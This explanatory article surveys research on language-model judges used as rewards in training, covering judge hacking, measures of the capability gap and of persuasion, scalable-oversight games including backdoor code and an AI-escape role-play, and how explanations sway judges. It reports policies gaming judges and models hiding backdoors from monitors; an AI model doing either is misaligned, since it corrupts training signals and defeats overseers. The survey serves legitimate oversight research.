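# How the Capability Gap Between a Policy and Its Judge Affects Persuasion of the Judge

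## Model judges, the policies they reward, and the question of the gap

A language model can act as a judge of another language model's work, reading an answer and returning a score or a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use judges to evaluate finished models and, increasingly, to train new ones. In training, the model that writes the answers is called the policy, and the judge's verdict on each answer serves as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. A known weakness of this method is that a policy can increase its reward by writing wrong answers that the judge accepts, as well as by getting more answers right. Researchers disagree about how much this depends on the relative strength of the two models, and about whether a stronger judge would fix the problem or only change which errors the judge accepts.

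### Why a model does the grading

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the output. It can compare the policy's final number with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or run tests on code the policy has written. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, credit it with producing strong reasoning models but add that it does not carry over easily to tasks where nobody can check the output directly.

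Much of what people want from a model is uncheckable in this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post from a Google DeepMind team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton list writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research as examples. Even code that passes its tests may be impossible to maintain. People could grade these things, but not fast enough, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. So a model does the grading. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide for developers who fine-tune the company's models, recommends using a language model as judge "when code falls short". Training on a model's verdicts is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

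For open-ended tasks, the judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward, which is to add up the weights of the criteria the judge marks as met, including negative weights for faults, and divide by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for sending the patient to hospital, 3 for asking about other medicines, and minus 4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that sends the patient to hospital, doesn't ask about other medicines and gets the dose wrong should score (5 − 4)/8, or about 0.13. If the judge overlooks the wrong dose, the answer scores 5/8, or about 0.63, which is five times the correct reward.

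### One step of training

Suppose the policy faces a single question. It writes a group of answers, eight for instance, each a fresh random sample, and the judge scores all eight. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers scoring above the group's average become more probable and those below it less probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model, introduced the algorithm that most such experiments now use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer an "advantage", which sets how hard the update pushes on that answer:

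advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

If the judge accepts two of the eight answers, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each accepted answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If the judge accepts six, the advantages are about +0.6 and −1.7. If it accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise explains that the advantage consists entirely of an answer's value relative to the other answers to the same prompt. An accepted answer therefore gets the largest advantage on questions where acceptances are rare, which tend to be the hard ones.

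In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), for example, the policy samples 8 answers to each of 8 grade-school mathematics problems per training step, and the judge evaluates all 64. For each one, the judge receives the problem and the proposed solution and is asked whether the final answer is correct, yes or no. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No". The judge is frozen, meaning that its parameters never change, and the run lasts 150 to 250 steps, or 9,600 to 16,000 verdicts.

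This calculation does not use the correct answer, so if one of the two accepted answers in the example above is wrong, it gets the same +1.7 as the right one.

Repeated training steps move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that the current policy writes, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical. A value of 5 (the unit is the nat) means that the policy's typical answer has become about 150 times as probable as it was at the start. GRPO as *DeepSeekMath* presents it subtracts a small multiple of the KL divergence from the objective, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting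 point. Many experiments omit this penalty. Wang trains without it, and Liu and colleagues omit it by default because they saw no gain from it. KL divergence is still useful for comparing policies in these experiments, because two policies may move very different distances in the same number of steps.

### Right answers, wrong answers and accepted answers

The judge in Wang's experiment is reference-free, meaning it sees the question and the policy's answer but has no correct answer to compare with. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, study judges that do compare the policy's answer with a stored one, and even those can accept answers they should reject. Tasks with no answer key naturally call for a reference-free judge, which has the harder job. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge scores how plausible an answer looks, since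 it has no access to the truth. A capable judge might solve the problem itself before it replies, but a plain yes-or-no prompt doesn't make it do so.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The following table uses invented data to show a policy's answers to the same 100 questions before and after training against a judge.

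| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the judge accepts | 36 | 36 |
| Right, but the judge rejects | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong, but the judge accepts | 18 | 48 |
| Wrong, and the judge rejects | 42 | 12 |
| Total the judge accepts | 54 | 84 |
| Total right | 40 | 40 |

Acceptance rose from 54 to 84, while accuracy stayed the same. All of the change came from the 60 wrong answers, where the false-positive rate (FPR) rose from 30% (18/60) to 80% (48/60). Zhou writes the acceptance rate as accuracy times the share of right answers accepted, plus the error rate times the FPR. After training, this gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.84.

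The formula also shows that the policy's accuracy limits how often the judge can be fooled. A policy that gets 90 of 100 questions right has only 10 wrong answers for the judge to wrongly accept, so the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A stronger policy is therefore not necessarily more dangerous, because on a fixed set of questions it also makes fewer mistakes.

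A developer with no answer key would see only the table's row for the total that the judge accepts, where a rise from 54 to 84 looks like success. Accuracy might climb for a while and then fall, and the developer would have no way to tell when to stop. Researchers avoid this problem by studying judges on tasks with known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a policy on mathematics problems and keep the known answers out of the judge's reward, so that they can compare verdicts with the truth afterwards. Much of the evidence on judges has this form, and much of it comes from 2026 preprints on small models. It is an open question whether mathematics is a good substitute for the tasks that motivate the use of judges, where answers can't be checked. Liu and colleagues study open-ended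 tasks, but they have to use a stronger model's verdicts in place of the truth.

### Persuasion without intent

Persuasion of the judge here means that the judge comes to accept wrong answers more often, as in the jump from 30% to 80% in the table. It does not require a plan, although the word suggests one.

Consider a hard question to which all eight of the policy's answers are wrong. One of them happens to end with a line claiming to have checked the arithmetic, and the judge accepts that one alone. It gets a large positive advantage, the other seven get small negative ones, and answers with such a line become slightly more probable next time. More of them then turn up in later groups, where they collect more reward. Lyu and colleagues put the condition in general form: a pattern gains strength only when the policy happens to produce it and the judge rewards it. The policy needs no representation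 of the judge, or of the difference between convincing and correct. (It might have one, but a rising false-positive rate would not be evidence of it.)

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) drew this distinction earlier for human evaluators. It coined "U-Sophistry" for misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally from ordinary training, as opposed to experiments in which researchers prompt a model to deceive or fine-tune it on malicious examples. The paper explains U-Sophistry by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once it becomes a target. Like a person under time pressure, a reference-free judge evaluates an answer partly by how it looks.

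Judge hacking is persuasion that arises because training optimizes the policy against the judge's verdicts. It is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without doing the task that the reward should measure. OpenAI calls it "grader hacking" and describes its symptom as high scores from the model grader but poor scores from human experts. Persuasion can also occur without hacking. A model that has never trained against a particular judge may still persuade it to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because someone has instructed the model to argue for that answer and it argues well.

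Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as the exploitation of *systematic* errors. If a judge accepts one wrong answer in five purely by chance, its errors add noise, but no kind of wrong answer earns more than another, and right answers still score better on average. A judge that accepts wrong answers when they are long or sound confident lets training increase reward by making answers longer or more confident. Two judges that start with the same false-positive rate may therefore perform quite differently later in training.

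### Strong policies, cheap judges

The capability gap is the difference in strength between judge and policy, and either can be the stronger model. In many small experiments the judge is the larger model. At the frontier, a developer may have no model stronger than the one in training, so the judge must be about equally strong or weaker. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for a previous-generation model to judge the next, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to happen. The graders that OpenAI's guide permits are models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, including small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano. But OpenAI is retiring the feature, so the list is weak evidence about current practice.

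Small judges are also cheaper. Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading answers to 1,000 medical tasks costs about $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model from Anthropic, and about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google. A small part of the difference arises because Claude graded one criterion per call and spent more effort on each, but most of it comes from Gemma's lower price per token. At those rates, grading 96,000 answers would cost nearly $13,000 with Claude and about $43 with Gemma. Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict also cost more to run. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run their reasoning judges as to train the policy, because every answer the policy samples needs a verdict.

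A developer who pays for a better judge presumably hopes for a better policy. Plesner and colleagues compare two students, one whose teaching assistant marks 30% of the homework wrongly and one whose assistant marks 10% wrongly. Most people would expect the second student to do better. Developers who use reasoning judges similarly hope that using more computation for supervision will extend the success of verifiable rewards to tasks whose answers can't be verified.

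Others doubt that a stronger judge is enough. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. Zhou argues that the problem comes from asking the judge for a verdict on an answer it can already see, and that a stronger judge asked in the same way would not simply catch the errors. The homework comparison leaves out strong optimization, since a student who learns from a careless marker does not usually hand in thousands of attempts and keep whatever habits earned ticks.

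### Three hypotheses

According to the gap account, the difference in capability between policy and judge determines how quickly and how badly the judge is fooled. Kenton and colleagues put this most concisely, writing that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The account is intuitive because finding the flaw in an argument takes skill, and a policy with more skill than the judge can produce flaws the judge can't find. On this view, an unchanged judge that is safe with today's policy becomes unsafe with a later, more capable one.

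On the judge account, persuasion depends on the judge's own quality, whatever the policy's strength. Before training begins, the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer and rejects others, and even a modest policy will produce the kinds it accepts if it is sampled enough. A stronger policy would then make little difference. Developers could test a judge once and trust the result across several generations of policy, which they could not do if the gap account were right.

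The most obvious experiment, training one policy against several judges, can't easily distinguish these accounts. With the policy fixed, a better judge also has a larger lead, so both accounts predict that it will resist persuasion better. Wang, who names the two accounts, points out that only a crossed design can separate them, one that varies both models and includes pairs with similar gaps but different judges. For example, on an invented scale of strength, a judge of 3 leads a policy of 1 by the same amount as a judge of 5 leads a policy of 3. The two judges should be persuaded at about the same rate if the gap matters, but the stronger judge should resist better if the judge's quality matters. The accounts could also both be partly right, with one determining how soon a judge is persuaded and the other how completely.

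Another hypothesis is that stronger judges are fooled only by subtler errors. A weak judge would then accept a wrong answer that gives a number without any working, while a strong judge would be fooled only by something like a page of sound reasoning with a slip in the last sum. This hypothesis concerns the kind of error rather than the amount, and it is compatible with either account. It would be wrong if strong judges still accept crude errors, or if the errors that fool weak judges are just as subtle. If it is right, a better judge might let fewer wrong answers through, but those would be the hardest to spot, so a person who audits the judge's verdicts by reading a sample would be less likely to notice a problem.

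## How the capability gap and the persuasion of a judge are measured

To test the gap account, researchers have to compare the strength of the policy and the judge. The policy writes answers and the judge marks them, so no single test applies to both. Researchers use several substitutes, which can rank the same two models differently. Persuasion is easier to measure, at least when researchers know the correct answers, but some measures of it give excellent scores to judges that are unfit for use.

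### Measures of the gap

The simplest measure is the parameter ratio, the number of parameters in the judge divided by the number in the policy. It is a fair guide to relative strength within a family of similarly trained models, but a poor one across families. Wang tests several judges on the answers of one policy with 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B). A Llama judge with 6.6 times the policy's parameters and an OLMo judge with 3.0 times as many are about equally good at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. The ratio also stays the same when a developer gives a model more time to reason. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a study of models as legal judges, Suttle and Lillis (2026) test several models at two reasoning settings and treat each setting as a separate judge.

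A more direct approach is to have both models solve the task. Kenton and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the mathematics problems the policy would train on, and it solved about 66% of them. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, peaking at about 73% on validation problems when it trained against this judge with no opponent. A gap measured only at the start of training can therefore have the wrong sign for much of the run.

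Solving a problem is also a different skill from marking someone else's answer. In Wang's experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 60.5% of 200 test problems and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B solved 58.5%, but the smaller model was slightly better at separating the same policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Both differences are too small to mean much, but the example shows that models can rank differently on the two skills.

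Subtracting one accuracy from another has a further problem, which is that it treats all percentage points alike. Going from 50% to 59% leaves most of the errors in place, while going from 90% to 99% removes nine errors in ten. The logit function stretches the scale near its ends to reflect this. For a probability p,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The logit of 0.5 is zero, and lower probabilities have negative logits. Going from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 to the logit, and going from 90% to 99% adds 2.40.

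Wang's own measure combines the logit with a score for how well the judge marks, the AUC. To find a judge's AUC, take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the judge scores the right one higher. Suppose it gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. It orders three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Scoring at random gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on where anyone sets the pass mark. Wang then defines, using values from before training,

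capability gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

For a 3B judge and a 0.5B policy, the AUC is 0.844 and the policy's accuracy is 0.33. The logits are ln(0.844/0.156) = 1.69 and ln(0.33/0.67) = −0.71, so the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For a 7B judge and a 1.5B policy, the AUC is 0.873 and the policy's accuracy is 0.61. The logits are 1.93 and 0.45, so the gap is 1.48, or 1.49 from Wang's unrounded figures.

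The 7B judge is the better judge but has the smaller gap, because it faces a much better policy. The gap account therefore predicts that the 3B judge will resist persuasion for at least as long in training, while the judge account predicts that the 7B judge will resist for longer. The table adds two more of Wang's pairings.

| Judge | Policy | Parameter ratio | Judge's AUC | Policy's accuracy | Capability gap |
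|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 0.33 | 2.40 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 0.33 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.702 | 0.61 | about 0.41 (from rounded figures) |

The 1.5B and 7B judges have fairly similar gaps, although one judges far better than the other. The Qwen3 judge is weaker than its policy by parameter count, about as good at solving problems, and stronger by Wang's formula.

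That last result casts doubt on the formula's zero point. A judge that scores answers at random has an AUC of 0.5, so its logit is zero and its gap against the 0.5B policy would be 0 + 0.71 = 0.71. The formula therefore rates random scoring as stronger than the policy, because guessing produces an AUC of 0.5 but almost never solves an arithmetic problem. Comparing gaps is safer than interpreting their absolute values, but it still assumes that one unit of logit AUC represents the same difference in ability as one unit of logit accuracy, and there is no particular reason it should. Wang also added the formula after analysing the main results.

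The gap also depends on how its inputs are measured. Wang measures the policy's accuracy with greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks the most probable next token. During training the policy samples at random instead, and in the first ten steps against the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy got only about 24% of its answers right. Using that figure would raise the gap from 2.40 to 2.84. The AUC depends partly on the policy, so it does not measure the judge's quality alone. The 3B judge has an AUC of 0.844 on the 0.5B policy's answers but 0.808 on the 1.5B policy's, perhaps because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

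Elo ratings, which come from chess, rate players purely on their results against each other. The expected share of games that A wins against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two players with equal Elo ratings each win half the time. A player 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and a player 400 points behind wins 9%. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) describes the rating as the logarithm of a player's strength, so adding the same constant to everyone's rating changes no prediction. An Elo difference is the logit of the win probability on a different scale, where 400 points equal a logit of about 2.30.

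The best-known Elo ratings of language models come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. These ratings cover many kinds of questions and put the judge and the policy on the same scale. But people may vote for answers they like over answers that are right, so a model's rating may partly reflect how persuasive the model is.

Researchers can also create a gap by hiding information from the judge. They might give two debaters a story and a question about it, but show the judge only the question and the passages the debaters quote. This creates a gap even if the debaters and the judge are copies of the same model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gap should ideally come from differences in capability as well, since a superhuman system would probably surpass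 people in reasoning and factual knowledge, not just in access to documents. Its experiments therefore include mathematics and logic questions on which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is often a weaker model. The two kinds of gap may call for different help. One accurate quotation can settle a question about a story, but a judge that can't follow a proof may gain nothing from seeing more of it. There is also no obvious way to express an information gap in Elo points or as a parameter ratio.

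### Measures of persuasion

Most measures of persuasion start from the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge returns a score, measuring FPR requires a pass mark. Wang sets each judge's pass mark before training so that 80% of the policy's right answers reach it, then keeps it fixed. Without this calibration, a lenient judge would look more gullible than a strict one that can tell right answers from wrong ones equally well. With these pass marks, the 7B judge initially accepted 16.1% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers, and the 1.5B judge accepted 44.9%.

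A judge that starts at 44.9% has less room to get worse than one that starts at 16.1%. Wang corrects for this with the fooled fraction, h, where FPR₀ is the rate before training:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

Against the 0.5B policy, the 7B judge's false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.161 to 0.47 late in training. This is a rise of 0.309 out of a possible 0.839, so h is about 0.37. Because h corrects for the starting rate, it can hide differences in the final rate. A judge whose FPR goes from 10% to 55% and one whose FPR goes from 50% to 75% both have h = 0.5, but the second is clearly worse to train against. It helps to report the FPR itself too, as Wang does.

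Onset and plateau describe how h changes over a run. Onset is the first training step at which h reaches a chosen threshold and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. Plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150, whether or not h has levelled off by then. With one Llama judge, h was still rising after step 150. The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. Wang specified 0.5 in advance, but h for the 7B judge levelled off below that, and three of its four runs with the 0.5B policy ended without an onset. The statistical model treats the onset in such a run as later than the last step, and Wang also reports onsets at a threshold of 0.3. Where the logs allow it, Wang also gives the KL divergence at onset, since policies can change at different speeds.

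All these numbers depend on knowing which answers are wrong, and the program that checks final answers makes mistakes. Wang's original checker required a particular marker before the final number. Some policies stopped writing the marker during training, so the checker counted their right answers as wrong. A less strict checker replaced it, but of 300 answers that it labelled wrong and judges accepted, 17 turned out to be right when read. Twelve of those came from the pairing of the 7B judge with the 1.5B policy, and better labelling lowers that pairing's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37. Such errors tend to count most against good judges, because they accept fewer answers that really are wrong.

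The FPR covers only half of a judge's possible mistakes. If an opponent in a debate talks the judge into rejecting right answers, the FPR needn't change at all. Kenton and colleagues instead track the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four combinations of answer and verdict. Write TP for right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected. Then

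MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every verdict is correct, 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. In the invented example from the previous section, where the judge went from accepting 18 wrong answers to accepting 48, its MCC falls from 0.59 to 0.13. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a falling MCC.

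They chose MCC partly because it depends less than plain accuracy on the balance of right and wrong answers, but the balance still has some effect. Suppose instead that the policy in that example improves until 90 of its 100 answers are right, while the judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The MCC falls from 0.59 to 0.49, although the judge is no easier to fool. A small fall in MCC is therefore weak evidence of hacking when the policy gets much better during the run.

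Suttle and Lillis need a measure that works without correct answers. They use cases on which appeal court judges disagreed, so no answer key exists. Two models, the advocates, write arguments for opposite parties, and a judge model decides who should win. Since each advocate argues for either party at random, the merits of the cases should even out, and a judge that paid no attention to the arguments would favour each advocate half the time. The judge's pairwise persuadability is

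p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate wins and n is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 of 100, p₂ is 50/200 = 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate wins every time. The value belongs to a judge and two particular advocates, so a judge may have a high p₂ with one pair and a low one with another. A high p₂ isn't necessarily a fault either. The advocate who wins may have made the better legal argument, and a court ought to listen to that. So p₂ measures sensitivity to the advocate, which is a different thing from accepting wrong answers.

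A judge that can't be persuaded does well on several of these measures. One that rejects everything has an FPR of zero, and one that always decides for whichever party comes first has a p₂ close to zero when the experimenter shuffles the order. Under Wang's rule, a judge whose scores are random accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, since it can't tell right from wrong. Training the policy wouldn't change these rates, so the judge's fooled fraction stays near zero and it never reaches an onset. Its AUC of 0.5 and MCC of about zero show that it is still useless.

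For this reason Wang required the judges in the later stages to have an AUC of at least 0.60 before training began, and two small models failed. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that a low p₂ may mean either that a judge relies on its own analysis or that it can't weigh arguments. To tell these apart, they ran extra trials, some with a single advocate and others with the order of the parties changed. Some models with a low p₂ did seem unable to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

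### Oversight as a game between unequal players

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to connect the size of a gap to the chance of successful supervision. The paper treats scalable oversight, the use of weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch or prevent something, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Engels and colleagues had many models play both roles against each other, recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini, and fitted Elo ratings to the results. Each model gets two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because a model may be good at detection and bad at deception.

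They then relate these task-specific ratings to the model's general rating, for which they use Chatbot Arena. Their hypothesis is a line with a flat stretch at each end. Below some general rating a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements don't help. Above that point the task rating rises in a straight line:

task rating = starting rating + slope × (general rating − threshold)

Above a higher threshold, the model plays as well as the game allows, and the line is flat again. A slope of 1 means that a 100-point increase in general rating raises the rating in the game by 100 points. To check this shape, the team had models write programs to play a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and the ratings roughly matched the expected shape. For the oversight games, they used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified including the flat stretches.

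In Debate, the game closest to this subject, two debaters (the Houdinis) argue for opposite answers over three rounds and a judge (the Guard) picks one. On questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, the judge's task rating rose with its general rating, while the debaters' task rating stayed flat as their general rating rose. Two of the three other question sets gave a similar pattern, and on the remaining one neither role improved much. Each set supplied only 20 questions. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because more capable debaters can argue better for both the wrong answer and the right one. A policy in ordinary training has no opponent, so the flat rating is not evidence that the policy's skill is harmless there.

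The other games gave different slopes. In Mafia, a party game in which five villagers try to identify one hidden killer, both roles improved with general rating, but the villagers improved faster. In a role-play about an AI trying to escape from its company, only the monitor improved. Backdoor Code, where the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard inspects it, was the worrying case, because the Houdini's performance rose steeply with general rating while the Guard's barely changed. More of the stronger models' backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. This is weak evidence against the idea that greater capability brings subtler deception, although the models were only prompted, not trained, to evade the Guard.

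### Chains of overseers

The win rates that people quote from the paper are for a general Elo gap of 400 points: 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for the escape game. They are estimates for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted if the oversight succeeds and then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's probability of success is the product of the Guard's win probabilities at each step. Engels and colleagues calculate this probability for chains of up to 20 steps and report the highest.

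Two invented examples show when a chain helps. Suppose both slopes are 1, the game favours the Guard by 600 points when the players have equal general ratings, and the system to oversee is 800 points above the first Guard. In a single step, the Guard is 800 − 600 = 200 points behind and wins 24% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each Guard is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, so all four win with probability 0.91⁴, or about 68%. If the game instead favours neither side and the system is 400 points above the first Guard, one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed less than 6% of the time. Splitting the gap lowers the chance of success in this case, and the paper proves that one step is best whenever the slopes are 1 and the game favours neither side.

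The 51.7% for Debate is less impressive than it looks beside the figures for the other games, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The search for the best chain included a single step as an option, so by the same estimate a lone judge 400 points below the debaters would do no better than 51.7%. The estimate also goes well beyond the data. General ratings in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two players were more than 274 points apart. The calculation extends the fitted lines and assumes that they never level off. It also multiplies the success rates of the links as if they were independent, though the paper concedes that errors in a real chain might compound.

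### Does the model assume the gap account?

Wang cites this work as pointing towards the gap account, and at first sight it has to, since an Elo prediction depends on nothing except the difference between two ratings. But those are task ratings, fitted separately for each role. The gap account is a claim about general capability, and the slopes decide how general capability enters. On the rising parts of the two lines,

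Guard's lead in the game = constant + (Guard's slope × Guard's general rating) − (Houdini's slope × Houdini's general rating)

On the gap account, the two slopes are equal, so adding 100 points to both models' general ratings changes nothing and only the general gap matters. On the judge account, the Houdini's slope is zero, so the last term is always zero and only the judge's general rating matters. This is roughly what Engels and colleagues found in Debate. With a Guard slope of 1, for example, a judge that wins half its games would win 64% after gaining 100 general points, however much the debaters had gained. If the slopes are unequal and both above zero, the gap and the general level of the two models both matter.

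The model doesn't assume the gap account, and its best-known result for judges contradicts that account. Wang's formula assumes more, because it gives the two logits equal weight when subtracting one from the other, while Engels and colleagues estimate their relative weight.

The Elo model assumes that each player has one rating per role that holds against all opponents, so an improvement in the judge multiplies its odds of winning by the same factor whether the Houdini is weak or strong. The model can't represent a judge that does well until the policy is some distance ahead and then suddenly fails, or one that does well against every family of policies except its own. If either happens, the fitted lines won't show it, and a researcher would have to look for it in the win rates of individual pairs.

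## How judges of different strength respond to the same arguments

The simplest way to compare judges is to show them all the same set of arguments. No policy is trained during the comparison, so the arguments stay fixed and any difference between two judges' verdicts has to come from the judges. If the experimenter also varies which model writes the arguments, the results can help decide between the gap account and the judge account, at least for arguments that no policy has adapted to a particular judge.

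### The same explanations, fourteen judges

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, ran such an experiment with questions about images, such as which country on a chart ends with the second-lowest income. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, and picked one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed answers to 180 questions and got 96 of them wrong. It also wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words in three styles: a plain justification, the chain of thought that accompanied the answer, and an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques, which range from expert endorsement to threats. The proposed answer to each question stayed the same across all the explanations.

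With no explanation, the 14 judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion, so the false-positive rate (FPR) rose from 57.6% to between 70.1% and 71.4%. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification. Cai and colleagues also had three models rate how rhetorical each technique's arguments were, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique reduced rejections.

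The averages combine very different results. The eight open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, lost about 20 points in each condition. Four of the six proprietary models lost between 4 and 13. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

A judge's strength only loosely predicts how well it resists persuasion. In the Qwen3-VL family, a plain justification lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 39.6 points for the 2B judge, 22.9 for the 8B judge and 17.8 for the 32B judge. But the 2B judge's rate could drop more because it started at two thirds. After seeing the justification, the 2B judge accepted 72.9% of wrong answers and the 32B judge accepted 74.0%. GPT-5.4 mini's rejection rate fell by only 4.2 points because it had accepted 82.3% of the wrong answers (its own) before reading any explanation. Across the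 14 judges, the rank correlation between accuracy when answering the questions themselves and resistance to a plain justification is only about 0.4, calculated from the published figures.

### A laxer threshold or poorer discrimination

An explanation might make a judge readier to accept any answer, or it might make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Both raise the FPR. Cai and colleagues separate them with signal detection theory, which treats the judge's impression of each answer as a number. Right answers tend to get higher numbers than wrong ones, in two overlapping bell curves, and the judge accepts everything above a threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, so a lower c means a more lenient judge. Both come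 from two rejection rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Without explanations, the 2B Qwen judge rejected 66.7% of wrong answers and 60.7% of right ones. The z values are 0.43 and 0.27, which gives d′ = 0.16 and c = 0.35. With a plain justification, it rejected 27.1% of wrong answers and 23.8% of right ones, which gives d′ = 0.10 and c = −0.66. The judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones in both conditions, but the justification changed it from strict to lenient. The next table shows the effect of a plain justification on seven of the judges and on the average.

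| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.5% → 32.3% | 90.5% → 89.3% | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 61.5% | 77.4% → 83.3% | +0.04 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.4% → 67.0% | 93.9% → 92.9% | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% → 72.9% | 90.5% → 91.7% | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 56.2% → 74.0% | 72.6% → 90.5% | −0.60 | +0.22 |
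| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 59.4% → 82.3% | 79.3% → 95.2% | −0.77 | +0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 33.3% → 72.9% | 39.3% → 76.2% | −1.01 | −0.06 |
| Average of all 14 | 57.6% → 70.3% | 76.7% → 87.4% | −0.39 | +0.04 |

On average, the explanations made judges more willing to accept answers but had little effect on d′, their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The criterion moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges. Mean d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the style of explanation, but the confidence intervals include both zero and a modest loss. Each judge's d′ is noisy because there were so few answers. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's d′ fell by 0.28 with plain justifications but only 0.03 with chains of thought.

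Judges also accepted more right answers, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss most of the change.

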